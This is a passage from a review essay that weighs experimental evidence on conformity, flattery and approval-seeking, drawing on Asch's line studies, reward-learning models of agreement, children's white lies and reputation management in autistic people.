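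In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and three colleagues in Brussels repeated the walking experiment with a larger sample and infrared sensors, and found no effect. They then led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and the participants those experimenters tested did walk more slowly after reading the old-age words. The experimenters had apparently conveyed what they expected, much as the tone of a single "good" may have influenced the women who made up sentences for Rosenthal and colleagues. In 2018 more than twenty laboratories repeated a study in which thinking about professors had improved people's scores on a general knowledge test. Together they found a difference of well under one percentage point.

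Research on primed self-presentation has the same vulnerability. *Triggering Self-Presentation Efforts Outside of People's Conscious Awareness* (2012) reports three priming studies in which people presented themselves much as others did under explicit instructions, without realizing that anything had prompted them. In *Effects of Self-Monitoring on Processing of Self-Presentation Information*, high self-monitors who had seen words about making impressions were quicker than low self-monitors to link positive traits to themselves. But in an experiment from DeMarree, Wheeler and Petty's *Priming a New Identity*, low self-monitors were the ones who responded to a prime, seeing more words about luck after the number 7 than after 13. DeMarree and colleagues theorize that primes temporarily change how people see themselves, and different theories could explain the different directions. However,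 chance is also a serious possibility when small studies of a doubtful technique find effects in opposite groups.

The failures weaken some of the mimicry experiments more than others. They count most against Lakin and Chartrand's use of hidden words, but other participants in that work were simply told to get along. Cheng and Chartrand used no hidden words, since their participants knew, or thought they knew, whom they were talking to. However, their finding depends on an interaction between personality and situation in hand-counted gestures, and effects of that kind need large samples. It is reasonable to accept that people copy gestures without noticing, and it is likely that they copy more when they want to be liked. The special selectivity of high self-monitors is a promising result that should be tested again on a much larger scale. The claim that the goal is unconscious has the least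 support, because the evidence for it came mainly from priming, and because a conscious wish to be liked, together with well-practised responses to other people, could produce the same copying.

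## Conformity to a group and the role of reward

People lose nothing by copying a stranger's foot-shaking, but agreeing aloud with a group that is obviously wrong means saying something false in front of witnesses. Many people do it anyway. The early explanations were that they want the group to accept them or that they trust its judgement. Neuroscientists later proposed that agreement is rewarding in itself, much as money is, and that people learn to conform as they learn any other rewarded behaviour. If they are right, conformity would be a good example of approval-seeking built by reward. The evidence for the first two explanations is fairly strong, but recent experiments have made the third look doubtful.

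### Asch's line experiment

The best-known experiments on conformity are those of the American psychologist Solomon Asch. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes how a male college student joined about eight others for what seemed to be a test of visual judgement. The experimenter showed them a line, and each in turn said which of three other lines matched it in length. The others were confederates of the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all chose the same wrong line, which was too long or too short by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student answered next to last.

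Participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these trials. Another 37 students judged the same lines without a group, and 35 of them made no mistakes. But participants differed widely. Of the 123 participants, 29 never went along with the group, while slightly more than a quarter did so on at least eight of the twelve trials. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes accounts of the experiment for stressing how many people conformed, when most of the answers were independent.

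The pressure was mild. Asch told the confederates not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or act surprised, and the experimenter showed neither pleasure nor displeasure at anyone's answer. Nobody openly rewarded agreement, so any reward must have come from the agreement itself or from what participants imagined the others would think.

If giving in had been rewarding, for instance because it relieved the awkwardness, participants should have given in more as the session went on. Asch tested this with 19 students who faced 36 wrong majorities instead of 12. They averaged 4.05 errors in the first twelve trials, 4.68 in the next twelve and 4.78 in the last twelve, and these differences were not statistically significant. Most students continued as they had begun. They learned little during the session, though they may have learned to go along with groups long before it.

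*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how errors changed with the group's size and unanimity. A single opponent had almost no effect, with errors on 3.6% of trials. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger groups added little. If one other person gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. They also fell, to 9%, when one confederate chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. This confederate did not support the right answer, so participants may have found it easier to disagree because someone else was doing so. But he also showed them that people in the room could misjudge the lines, which gave them a reason to trust the majority less.

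The interviews afterwards support both explanations. Some participants had quickly decided that the group was right and they were wrong. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, and others took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which is another reason to be careful with people's reports of their own approval-seeking.

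### Public and anonymous answers

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave these two kinds of influence the names they still have, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that produce good feeling when someone meets them. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". In Asch's experiment, a student who wants the group to accept him is under normative influence, and a student who trusts eight other people's eyesight over his own is under informational influence.

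To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard had some students at New York University repeat Asch's task face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each of these students believed that he was "Subject No. 3" and that the lights on his panel showed three other people's answers, but an accomplice controlled the lights. All the students judged one series of lines while they could see them and another from memory, so there were 24 trials on which the rest of the group was wrong.

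Students made 7.08 errors on average face to face and 5.92 in the anonymous condition. If anonymity removes the wish for acceptance and changes nothing else, this wish accounts for the difference of 1.16 errors, or about a sixth of those made face to face. Asch found a much larger drop in errors, from 36.8% to 12.5%, when a student who had arrived "late" wrote his answers down while the others spoke theirs, though only 14 students took part in this version.

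The two experiments probably had different results because the students' answers were more private in Asch's. His group never learned what the latecomer had written. Deutsch and Gerard's students thought a light showed the others what Subject No. 3 had answered, and many did not realize that the others couldn't tell who Subject No. 3 was. A sixth is therefore likely to be an underestimate. Even Asch's version was not completely private, since all but one of the 14 students assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

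The conformity that remains in private is harder to interpret. Much of it probably comes from trust in the others' judgment. Deutsch and Gerard point out that a person would also doubt his eyes if a reliable measuring instrument contradicted them, and nobody agrees with an instrument to be liked. But habit could produce the same result. Anonymity removes what a student can gain by agreeing, much as feeding a rat removes the value of the food. The cue remains, because he still learns what everyone else answered. If years of getting on with people have taught him to agree when others are unanimous, he might also do so behind a partition.

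Writing down an answer first made a surprisingly large difference. Anonymous students made 3.90 errors when they wrote their own judgement on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers, and only 1.38 when they wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter. Writing an answer down provides no new evidence about the line, although it does prevent a student from misremembering his first judgement. If the anonymous students had conformed purely because they trusted the group, writing their answers down should have mattered less. Deutsch and Gerard think the students also felt some pressure to be true to their own judgement, and that writing it down strengthened this pressure.

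In a further version, anonymous students learned that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling obliged to the other members, which nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that belonging to a group had increased normative influence. But because the prize was for accuracy, a student who saw the right answer and gave the wrong one was hurting the group he felt obliged to. His behaviour makes more sense if he thought teammates who wanted the tickets must be judging carefully, in which case the prize increased informational influence too.

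In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) had people make judgements with partners they believed were either humans or computers. Computers produced all the partners' responses, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Brain activity differentiates between types of social influence*. Participants conformed more when they were less confident, whichever kind of partner they thought they had. They also conformed more to partners who conformed to them, but only if they believed the partner was human. People seem to treat answers from both humans and computers as evidence, but to reciprocate agreement only with partners they believe are human.

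### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to report what they see. In *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), 202 students in Bern each judged lines alongside five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of the ten trials. Students who were not paid for correct answers followed the group on 33% of these six trials, close to Asch's result seventy years earlier. Students who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer followed it on 25%.

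Someone who believes the group is right should follow it whether or not money is at stake, and perhaps more readily if it is. The drop therefore suggests that some unpaid students knew the right answer but conformed as a tactic, because of what they expected to gain or lose. The remaining 25% could be trust or habit, but some students may also have thought a franc was too little to be worth looking odd for.

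The effect of reward also depends on the difficulty of the task. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and two colleagues in which people identified figures they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The groups were small, but two kinds of influence would produce this pattern. Money encourages people to give the answer they know on an easy task, and to rely on others who might know it on a hard one.

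Franzen and Mader's students also answered five political questions after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. On average, the share of students saying yes was 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes. For example, 72% said trade unions should have more power when the group had said yes, compared with 29% when it had said no. The students gave no private answers, so it is unclear whether they had changed their minds or were only being agreeable. A questionnaire on the need for approval did not predict who conformed when judging the lines, except slightly among women.

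### The claim that agreement is a reward

Asch disliked explanations of conformity in terms of reward and punishment. He thought they were roughly plausible but did little more than redescribe the behaviour, because nobody had observed the rewards directly. Fifty years later, neuroscientists believed they could observe these rewards in the brain.

The argument relies on the error term of the reward-learning formula, r − V, which is negative when a reward falls short of what a person expected. In the social version of the formula, matching the group counts as a reward. Someone who rates a face as attractive and then learns that the group disagrees has received less reward than she expected, so she will rate the face closer to the group's opinion next time.

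Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, looked for this error with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants rated the attractiveness of women's faces, saw what they believed was a group's average rating, and later rated the faces again. When the group disagreed with them, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, a region involved in processing conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that responds when people expect a reward. The size of these changes predicted whether participants would later move towards the group's rating. Klucharev said in a press release, the basis of Medical Xpress' *Brain mechanisms of social conformity* (2009), that people often adjust their opinions automatically, and that the signal marks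 "probably the most fundamental social mistake", being too different from others.

*The neuroscience of social conformity* (Stallen and Sanfey, 2015) describes a later experiment in which Klucharev and his co-workers used magnetic stimulation to temporarily reduce activity in the frontal region. People then adjusted their ratings less, which is stronger evidence that the region contributes to the adjustment. It might do so by registering a lost reward or merely by detecting a discrepancy.

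The shifts in opinion also need careful measurement. Someone who gives a face the lowest possible rating can only repeat it or raise it, and the group's rating can only be the same or higher, so she may appear to follow the group when she is only being inconsistent. Gorin, Klucharev and colleagues (2021), in *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, allowed for this in a study of how trustworthy faces look. After a half-hour break, participants moved towards the group's rating on 46% of trials, repeated their own on 28% and moved away from the group on 26%. The shift towards the group remained when the researchers considered only faces with middling first ratings, so the influence seems to be real, although participants did not move towards the group on more than half of all trials.

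The learning behind conformity may not be social. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarizes two experiments by Ivanchei and colleagues, in which people learned to change their ratings of photographs equally well whether or not the setting was social. If a number that doesn't come from a group has the same effect as one that does, the change can be explained without a wish to fit in.

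### Why activity in a reward area does not prove reward

The ventral striatum responds to money and food, but it may also respond to things that are not rewarding. Suppose it responds in 80% of situations that involve reward and 40% of those that do not (these numbers are invented). If a researcher thinks there is an even chance that agreement is rewarding, and then finds that the area responds to it, the probability rises only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. The finding is some evidence that agreement is rewarding, but its strength depends on how often the area responds to things that are not.

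It also responds to many other things, including novelty, unpleasant events and the imitation of simple body movements, according to *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026). The paper also cites a failed attempt to find a neural signal common to social and ordinary rewards.

An error signal also doesn't have to be about reward. A traveller whose watch disagrees with the station clock corrects the watch without feeling deprived of a reward. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019) make the same point about opinions in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*. People may move towards a majority simply because they are trying to be accurate and treat the majority as a reference.

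Mistry and Liljeholm therefore looked for evidence of reward in behaviour. Rewards make the things that accompany them more attractive, which is why gamblers come to value casino chips. If agreement is rewarding, it should have the same effect. In one experiment, 30 students watched imaginary gamblers, some who always chose with the majority and others who always chose against it. The students liked the conformists more, and later followed a conformist's recommendation over a dissenter's 69% of the time when the two had won equal amounts.

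This result supported the reward account, but the study had several weaknesses. The money was fictitious, the other gamblers were computer-generated, and the students saw no payoffs while learning about the gamblers. The students could reasonably have taken agreement with a majority as a sign of good judgement. Liking someone who seems sensible is also different from enjoying agreement oneself.

### Real choices, real money and the colours

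Mauter and Liljeholm, from the same laboratory, removed these weaknesses in two studies. They recruited American adults online and analysed data from 359 of them. Participants played under names they chose themselves, in groups of three real people who made their choices at the same time. On each of 120 gambling trials they chose between two abstract shapes, and then saw what the others had chosen and what each shape had paid. The program then reduced the smaller payoff to zero, so that every choice either won or lost. Participants received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 depending on their winnings.

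The two shapes on any trial drew their payoffs from the same range, so participants could not learn which was better from the other players' choices. Everyone also saw both payoffs immediately. Mauter and Liljeholm argue that participants therefore had no rational reason to follow the others for information. This is nearly right, but participants had to keep track of six shapes and may not have worked out how the payoffs were arranged. Someone who had lost track might have taken the others' choices as a hint about which shapes usually paid well.

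Participants in the first study conformed to the group. They were more likely to stay with a shape that had just lost, when it came up again, if both other players had also chosen it than if neither had. The effect was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 15 percentage points. But the other players could not praise or criticize anyone, and agreeing with them earned no money.

The study used the colours to test whether this agreement was rewarding. After each choice, both shapes took on a background colour that depended on the outcome. For example, one colour might always follow a win when all three players had agreed, and another a win when the participant had chosen alone. The colours did not help participants choose between the shapes. On 30 additional trials, participants chose without feedback, in some cases between two new shapes that differed only in colour. Before and after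 the game, they also rated how pleasant each colour was.

In both studies, participants chose colours paired with full agreement no more often than colours paired with dissent, whether the colours had accompanied wins or losses. In the first study, ratings rose for colours paired with winning but did not depend on agreement. If agreement were rewarding in the way money is, the colours paired with it should have become more attractive.

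The second study divided 240 people into two groups. One repeated the first study, and the other played for a charity of each participant's choice, because people often feel social pressure to be generous, which might make agreement matter more to them. The charity group showed no preference for agreement colours either.

### Two equations for conformity

Mauter and Liljeholm also compared two accounts of how people learned from each other. Let m be the money a shape has just paid and c the number of other players who chose it, which can be 0, 1 or 2. In the social-reward account, agreement is a second kind of payment:

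V ← V + α(m + γc − V)

V is the value of the shape, α is the speed of learning, and γ is how much each agreeing player is worth. In the copying account, people learn about money and about other players' choices separately:

V ← V + α(m − M) + β(c − C)

M is the payoff a person has come to expect from the shape, C is the number of others she expects to choose it, and V is their sum. β is how fast she learns from what others do.

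The two equations behave differently at the average fitted values from the first study. In the social-reward equation, α was 0.06 and γ was 0.08. Suppose payoffs are measured in dollars and a shape worth 2 has just paid nothing. If both others chose it, its new value is 2 + 0.06(0 + 0.16 − 2) = 1.89. If neither did, it is 2 + 0.06(0 − 2) = 1.88. Agreement raises the new value by only 0.01, too little to noticeably change anyone's next choice.

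In the copying equation, α was 0.05 and β was 0.13. If M is 2 and C is 1, V starts at 3. After a loss on which both others chose the shape, V becomes 3 + 0.05(0 − 2) + 0.13(2 − 1) = 3.03. If neither chose it, V becomes 3 − 0.10 − 0.13 = 2.77. The difference is now 0.26, and agreement has made the shape slightly more attractive even though it lost.

The copying equation fitted the choices better in both studies, on a measure that penalizes a model for each adjustable number. This is probably because people learned slowly from money, since single payoffs were mostly chance, but responded quickly to one another. The social-reward equation uses one learning speed for both. It could produce the same immediate effect only if γ were about 2.2, but then a shape that both others kept choosing would eventually gain about $4.30 in value, almost as much as the average payoff of the better shapes. Adding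 a social reward to the copying equation did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra number. The copying equation alone scored better than the combination for 89 of 119 participants in the first study and 190 of 240 in the second.

The better fit alone does not show that people didn't enjoy agreement. If β equalled α and γ equalled 1, the two equations would predict the same choices between shapes. They differ mainly in how fast agreement acts and how much it counts, and someone could enjoy agreement and still learn from it quickly. The claim that conformity involved no reward therefore depends on the evidence from the colours.

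However, the colour test was not very sensitive. Even money, which everyone accepts as a reward, changed the colour ratings only slightly in the first study, and not consistently among people playing for charity. In the second study, participants preferred winning colours to losing ones only if they had won alone. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest that agreement may have spoiled the satisfaction of being right. The test could easily have missed a small social reward. With γ at 0.08, agreement with both players would be worth 16 cents, compared with average payoffs of $2 or $4.50.

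But a reward that small would hardly have affected the choices either, so it does not help the social-reward account. A reward large enough to explain the conformity through this equation should have made some difference to the colours. The results are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the account, in which agreement works like extra money.

### Whether approval builds the habit

The simple version would most directly make conformity a product of approval. If agreeing with others is still rewarding because it has so often led to approval, each agreement should strengthen the tendency to agree. But Asch's students did not conform more over 36 trials, and the colours paired with agreement did not become more appealing. The brain signals that Klucharev and colleagues recorded are compatible with this kind of learning but could have other explanations.

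The experiments are weaker evidence against a habit formed long ago, because their colours could detect only a reward that people were still getting. A habit need not store any value, so a person whose parents rewarded agreement might go on agreeing long after it stopped giving her pleasure. Mauter and Liljeholm themselves note that copying may make it easier to form inflexible habits.

Even if conformity is a habit that wins approval, approval may not have formed it. Deutsch and Gerard observe that people learn from birth that others' judgements are often reliable. A child who copies how her parents cross the road arrives safely whether or not they smile at her, and after enough crossings she might copy by default. Copying can also come before any reward for it, as it does in language models, which learn from human text before anyone rates their answers.

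The gambling task also differs from a meeting with a manager. The players were strangers who knew each other only as names on a screen and would never meet, and none of them could thank, tease or exclude anyone. Mauter and Liljeholm accept that reward may matter more when people conform to avoid ostracism or harassment. The older experiments suggest that it does matter when others are present, because people conformed less when they could answer privately and when they were paid to be accurate. An employee who nods along in a meeting could be copying her colleagues, trusting them and protecting her position all at once, but only protecting her position depends on their good opinion.

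A version of the gambling task in which the other players could react would test the role of approval directly. One colour would appear after the others thanked the participant for agreeing, and another after they ignored the agreement. If only the first colour became more attractive, approval would be rewarding and agreement only a way to get it. The experimenter could then stop the thanks and see how long the participant kept agreeing.

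## When children flatter and when they do not

Adults come to an experiment with decades of practice at pleasing people, so experimenters can rarely tell whether adults learned this by winning approval. Children have had much less practice. Sidney Jourard believed that adults reward children for projecting a pleasing image. If he was right, children should be frank at first and start to flatter as the rewards accumulate. They are frank at first, but they start to flatter at about the age when they begin to reason about other people's thoughts, so rewards may not be the main cause. Some of their praise also looks more like kindness than flattery.

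### The drawing test

In a 2007 study, the psychologists Genyue Fu and Kang Lee asked children aged three to six to rate drawings, both with the artist absent and with the artist present. The drawing was the same each time, so a higher rating in front of the artist was probably flattery. The artists included adults and children, some of whom the participants knew.

According to University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, three-year-olds rated a drawing the same way whoever had made it and whether or not that person was there. About half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist. Five- and six-year-olds flattered both strangers and people they knew, but praised the people they knew more.

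If rewards slowly strengthened flattery in every child, most four-year-olds should flatter a little. An even split between those who flatter and those who do not looks more like something that some children have worked out and others have not. Hamilton and Lind (2016), in *Audience effects*, note that explicit mentalising, or deliberate reasoning about what others think, does not develop before about four. But some parents start teaching manners earlier than others, which could explain the split equally well.

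Lee thinks adults flatter either out of gratitude for past favours or as an investment in future ones. "We don't know which the child is doing," he told the magazine, but he suspected investment, since the older children also flattered strangers, to whom they presumably owed nothing. This inference is weak, because a child who has learned to say something nice whenever an artist is looking at her will say it to strangers too, without thinking about the future.

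Fu and Lee's follow-up is better evidence. As Chevallier and colleagues describe it, six-year-olds raised their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again than for people they might never see again. In the first experiment, the artist's arrival gave the child a face to look at, someone who might be hurt, and someone to be polite to, all at once. In the follow-up, these were present for both kinds of artist, and the main difference was whether the child could expect to meet the artist again. Manners or kindness alone would not produce this result, because children are also expected to be polite to people they may never see again, and a harsh rating would hurt those people just as much.

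Reward learning could still have contributed. A child may have found that pleasing a teacher brings rewards for months, but pleasing a visitor only for an afternoon. She may also like a person more if she expects to see them again, and so like their drawing more. But she can't see a future meeting in the room, so her response to the prospect of one is harder to explain as a reaction to a cue. The developmental psychologist Gail Heyman also concluded that young children adjust their behaviour strategically to improve their reputations. She based this on three studies of 210 Chinese preschoolers that used versions of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. Heyman suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* that such tests partly measure how much children want approval.

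### Autistic boys and the same test

Chevallier and colleagues used the drawing test to find out what a person needs to be able to flatter. They expected people with little interest in social contact to flatter less, and they took autism as an example of this. They tested 18 autistic boys and 18 non-autistic boys, aged about 12 to 15 and matched for age and IQ.

Each boy rated ten drawings from 1 to 7 for one experimenter, who then left. A second experimenter came in, looked through the pile and asked him to rate two of the middling drawings again. She exclaimed that one was her own and made no comment about the other. The same woman heard both ratings, so her presence alone could not explain a difference between them.

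The non-autistic boys raised their rating of her drawing by 1.00 point on average, and their rating of the other drawing by 0.03. The autistic boys raised their rating of her drawing by 0.11 and lowered their rating of the other by 0.17, but neither change was statistically different from zero.

These averages do not establish that autistic boys don't flatter. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the autistic boys varied far more. The non-autistic boys kept their ratings of the experimenter's drawing the same or raised them by up to two points, while the autistic boys' changes ranged from a three-point drop to a three-point rise. The 95% confidence interval for the autistic boys' average change was −0.74 to 0.96, which nearly included the other group's average.

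Boys who reported enjoying social situations more also flattered more, with a correlation of 0.53 across both groups. The correlation with enjoyment of physical pleasures was only 0.09. But one of the social items is about how happy a boy would be to overhear his teacher praising him to the principal, which has more to do with approval than with company. The correlation may therefore partly mean that boys who like praise also flatter more.

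### Less interest in approval, or less tracking of opinion

Someone might fail to flatter because he does not much care what the artist thinks of him, or because he does not keep track of it. Chevallier and colleagues favour the first explanation but accept that their experiment cannot establish it. They point out that understanding is not enough, since a person can know what would please someone and have no interest in doing it.

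Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, favour the second. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations to charity, both alone and in front of an observer. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, participants were told that a computer error meant someone had to write down their choices. Non-autistic adults gave more when watched, especially those who had given least when alone, but autistic adults did not. Yet both groups did better on a simple attention test when watched, so the autistic adults had noticed and responded to the observer.

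Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people lack the ability to take into account what others think of them. Caltech's announcement of the study said this ability "seems to be completely lacking" in them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten autistic adults and eleven others, the numbers in NEJM's summary for clinicians. The result would be the same if the autistic participants knew what the observer might think but did not care.

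A second experiment with donations, *Reputation management* (2013), supports a milder conclusion. It compared 19 autistic adults with 20 others, and for half of the participants the observer also received their donations and could later give something back. Hamilton and Lind report that non-autistic adults again gave more when watched, and more still when they hoped for something in return. Autistic adults expected less in return. The researchers concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputations but are less inclined to do so spontaneously. An observer who can repay a gift looks the same as one who cannot, so the non-autistic adults' extra generosity toward observers who could repay them probably came from expecting repayment.

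Evidence from children is a problem for both explanations. Cage, Bird and Pellicano (2016), in *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, tested 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic children aged 7 to 14. The children decided how many of ten points to give to players they met in an online game, once in private and once while another child wrote down their choices. Autistic children gave slightly less when watched. The non-autistic children did not give more when watched either, so the task cannot show that autistic children lack a response that other children have.

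In another task, each child learned that he had come first or eighth out of ten in a game, and chose whether to save his position where others could see it. After coming eighth, 20 of 32 non-autistic children and 14 of 31 autistic children declined. Of the children who came first, only one non-autistic child and two autistic children declined. Both groups were much more likely to hide a bad result than a good one, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Cage and colleagues compared the eighth-place numbers with chance and found no clear preference in either group, but the comparison with the children who came first is more useful.

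The autistic children also reported on a questionnaire that they wanted friends as much as the others did, and they were as likely to choose a two-player game over playing alone. This counts against the idea that autistic children in general have little social motivation. However, wanting friends correlated with hiding a bad score only among the non-autistic children (r = 0.40), so the two groups may protect their reputations for different reasons.

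Hamilton and Lind lean towards the tracking explanation because brain imaging links audience effects more strongly to areas involved in thinking about other minds than to those involved in motivation. They admit that the existing data cannot easily separate this explanation from the motivational one. Their imaging argument also shares a weakness with the research on conformity and reward, because activity in a brain area is compatible with several processes. A later review, *I see you, you see me*, describes audience effects in autistic people as often ambiguous. The safest reading is that many autistic people adjust less to an audience when they are not told that their reputation is at stake, and that nobody yet knows why.

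People can respond less to an audience without caring less about others. In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) replicated an earlier finding that autistic adults give more money than non-autistic adults to people they do not feel close to. Someone who already gives generously to strangers in private has less room to become more generous when watched.

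### Kindness as a rival explanation

A reader named Nina Truscott wrote to University of Toronto Magazine to object that both of Lee's reasons for flattery were self-serving. Perhaps the child is being kind and does not want to hurt the artist's feelings. This is a serious rival explanation, because kindness and flattery lead to the same behaviour in the basic drawing test. Varying the artist's feelings can help distinguish them, because a kind child should praise a sad artist more than one who doesn't mind being bad at drawing, whereas a child who wants to be liked has some reason to praise both.

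Felix Warneken and Emily Orlins tested when children flatter in *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (2015). Children sorted drawings into good and bad piles, and an experimenter then showed them a poor drawing of her own. She was either sad about her lack of talent or content with it. Big Think's *Around Age Seven, Kids Lie More to Spare Others’ Feelings* gives the results for about 80 children. When the artist was sad, 57% of five-year-olds put her drawing in the good pile, compared with 71% of seven- and eight-year-olds and 75% of ten- and eleven-year-olds. The figures were 29%, 29% and 8% when she was content. Some of the honest children were kind in another way, such as telling her to keep practising.

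Sun, Du and Cui (2026), in *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, varied the artist's presence as well as the artist's feelings. They asked 393 children in a Chinese city to put a bad painting in a bag for good paintings or a bag for bad ones. These are the percentages who called it good:

| Artist | Aged 4–5 | Aged 6–11 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, in the room | 57.9% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
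| Sad, absent | 48.7% | 71.7% | 62.6% |
| Indifferent, in the room | 33.3% | 35.6% | 34.7% |
| Indifferent, absent | 17.9% | 16.1% | 17.2% |

The artist's sadness mattered much more than the artist's presence, adding 41 to 45 percentage points overall compared with 13 to 18. The change with age was also almost entirely a response to sadness. Older children were no more inclined than younger ones to praise an indifferent artist, which is odd if growing up mainly means learning to win approval. The statistical support for this age pattern is mixed. Sun and colleagues report an interaction with age in one analysis, but no single interaction is significant in their fullest model.

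Kindness does not fully explain the results in the table either. Nearly two thirds of the children praised the painting of a sad artist who was not there. Nobody had told them that the artist would hear the verdict, and unheard praise could not comfort the artist. The children may have assumed that the experimenter would pass it on, or they may have wanted to please the experimenter, who had just told them a sad story. Sun and colleagues mention another possibility, that children follow a simple script, "if someone is sad, be nice". Such a script would be a habit in the strict sense, because sadness would trigger the praise whether or not the praise could help.

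Children could pick up a script like this without being rewarded for it. In the second part of Warneken and Orlins's experiment, an adult demonstrated a white lie. Afterwards, even the five-year-olds, who had shown only a trend before, lied significantly more to the sad artist than to the contented one.

Sun and colleagues' second experiment tested how 236 children aged 6 to 11 chose between being kind in the moment and giving useful criticism. The experimenter told about half of them that the artist was sad about the painting but hoped to improve it for a competition, and that an honest opinion might hurt but would help the artist revise it. Of the children told this, only 25.0% of those who met the artist praised the painting, and 11.9% of those who only heard about the artist did. These children may have been weighing the artist's interests, as Sun and colleagues believe. But the explanation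 also made it fairly obvious which answer a sensible adult would want, so some of the children may have been honest to please the experimenter.

The other half of the children judged the work of an artist who did not care how it had turned out, and their answers are the clearest sign of a motive other than kindness. Among the ten- and eleven-year-olds, eight of 20 praised the painting in front of the artist, while none of 20 did so when the artist was absent. The artist had shown no sadness for them to relieve, so politeness or a wish to be liked seems the more natural explanation, although the groups are small and an adult who claims not to care may be hiding disappointment. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinese concern with "face", meaning a person's standing in front of others. They had no comparison group from another culture, so a specifically Chinese explanation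 needs more evidence.

Kindness is harder to find among the youngest children. In *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers*, children went along with a researcher's mistaken opinion of some art 57.4% of the time. Their beliefs about how this would affect the researcher made no significant difference. Children with authoritative parents, who are warm but set firm rules, lied more. This gives Jourard's theory a little support, although the effect was only just significant and the study tested several other features of the family.

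### Pictures of eyes

If seeking a good reputation were a simple habit, the right cue, such as a picture of eyes, should trigger it even when nobody is there to impress. *Early Reputation Management* (Kelsey, Grossmann and Vaish, 2018) describes a 2005 experiment in which adults gave away more money in an anonymous computer game when the background showed a drawing of eyes than when it showed the laboratory's name. The next year, another team found that people contributed more money near pictures of eyes than near pictures of flowers. People know that pictures can't see them, so the eyes seemed to trigger good behaviour by themselves.

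Later evidence mostly contradicts this. Daniel Nettle and colleagues combined the existing experiments in 2013 and found that eyes made people more likely to give something, though not to give more. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and three colleagues published two further meta-analyses and found no effect on either the amount or the likelihood of giving. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, an attempt to reproduce the effect in adults, also found none.

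In Kelsey and colleagues' first experiment, 64 children aged three or five each opened a box containing four erasers and could put some in an envelope for the next child. The inside of the lid showed a photograph of eyes or flowers. The choice of photograph made no difference to their sharing. Among the three-year-olds, 9 of 16 shared when they saw eyes and 10 of 16 when they saw flowers. Nearly all the five-year-olds shared in both cases.

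Kelsey and colleagues suspected that the children had been too absorbed in the erasers to notice the photograph. In a second experiment, they gave 84 three-year-olds a short lesson about eyes, mouths or flowers, followed by a matching game with pictures that stayed in view. After the lesson about eyes, 71.4% of the children shared some stickers, compared with 57.1% for mouths and 35.7% for flowers. Only the difference between eyes and flowers was statistically significant, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many stickers they shared.

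This is weak evidence that eyes make children generous. About 59% of the three-year-olds in the first experiment shared without any lesson, so the low figure for flowers is more unusual than the high figure for eyes. Although the children were sharing different things in the two experiments, playing with flowers may have made them less generous, or the flower group may have happened to include more children who liked keeping stickers. A child who has just explained what eyes are for may also wonder whether someone is looking. She would then be responding to a possible observer, and the picture would only have reminded her of one.

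Real observers have had more effect on children than pictures of eyes. In a 2015 experiment that Kelsey and colleagues cite, five-year-olds were no more generous beside a drawing of eyes than beside flowers, but were more generous when an experimenter watched them. Among adults, even real observers do not always have an effect. In *Green when seen?*, people whose behaviour another participant could observe gave an average of €0.51 to an environmental organization, and those whose behaviour nobody could observe gave €0.52.

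The failures with pictures are evidence against a crude reflex that any pair of eyes can trigger, but much weaker evidence against reward learning. A child who had learned only from rewards would also have learned to ignore photographs, because they never respond to generosity with a smile, as people do.

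## Learning from likes on social media

Social media platforms store the time of each post and the number of likes it received. This gives a much better record of how adults are rewarded with approval than we have for children, since nobody has counted the smiles a child gets for pleasing people. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, give another reason to study these records. People in a laboratory tend to concentrate on the experimenter's goal, but in ordinary life they post when they are tired, stressed or distracted, and habits have more influence then.

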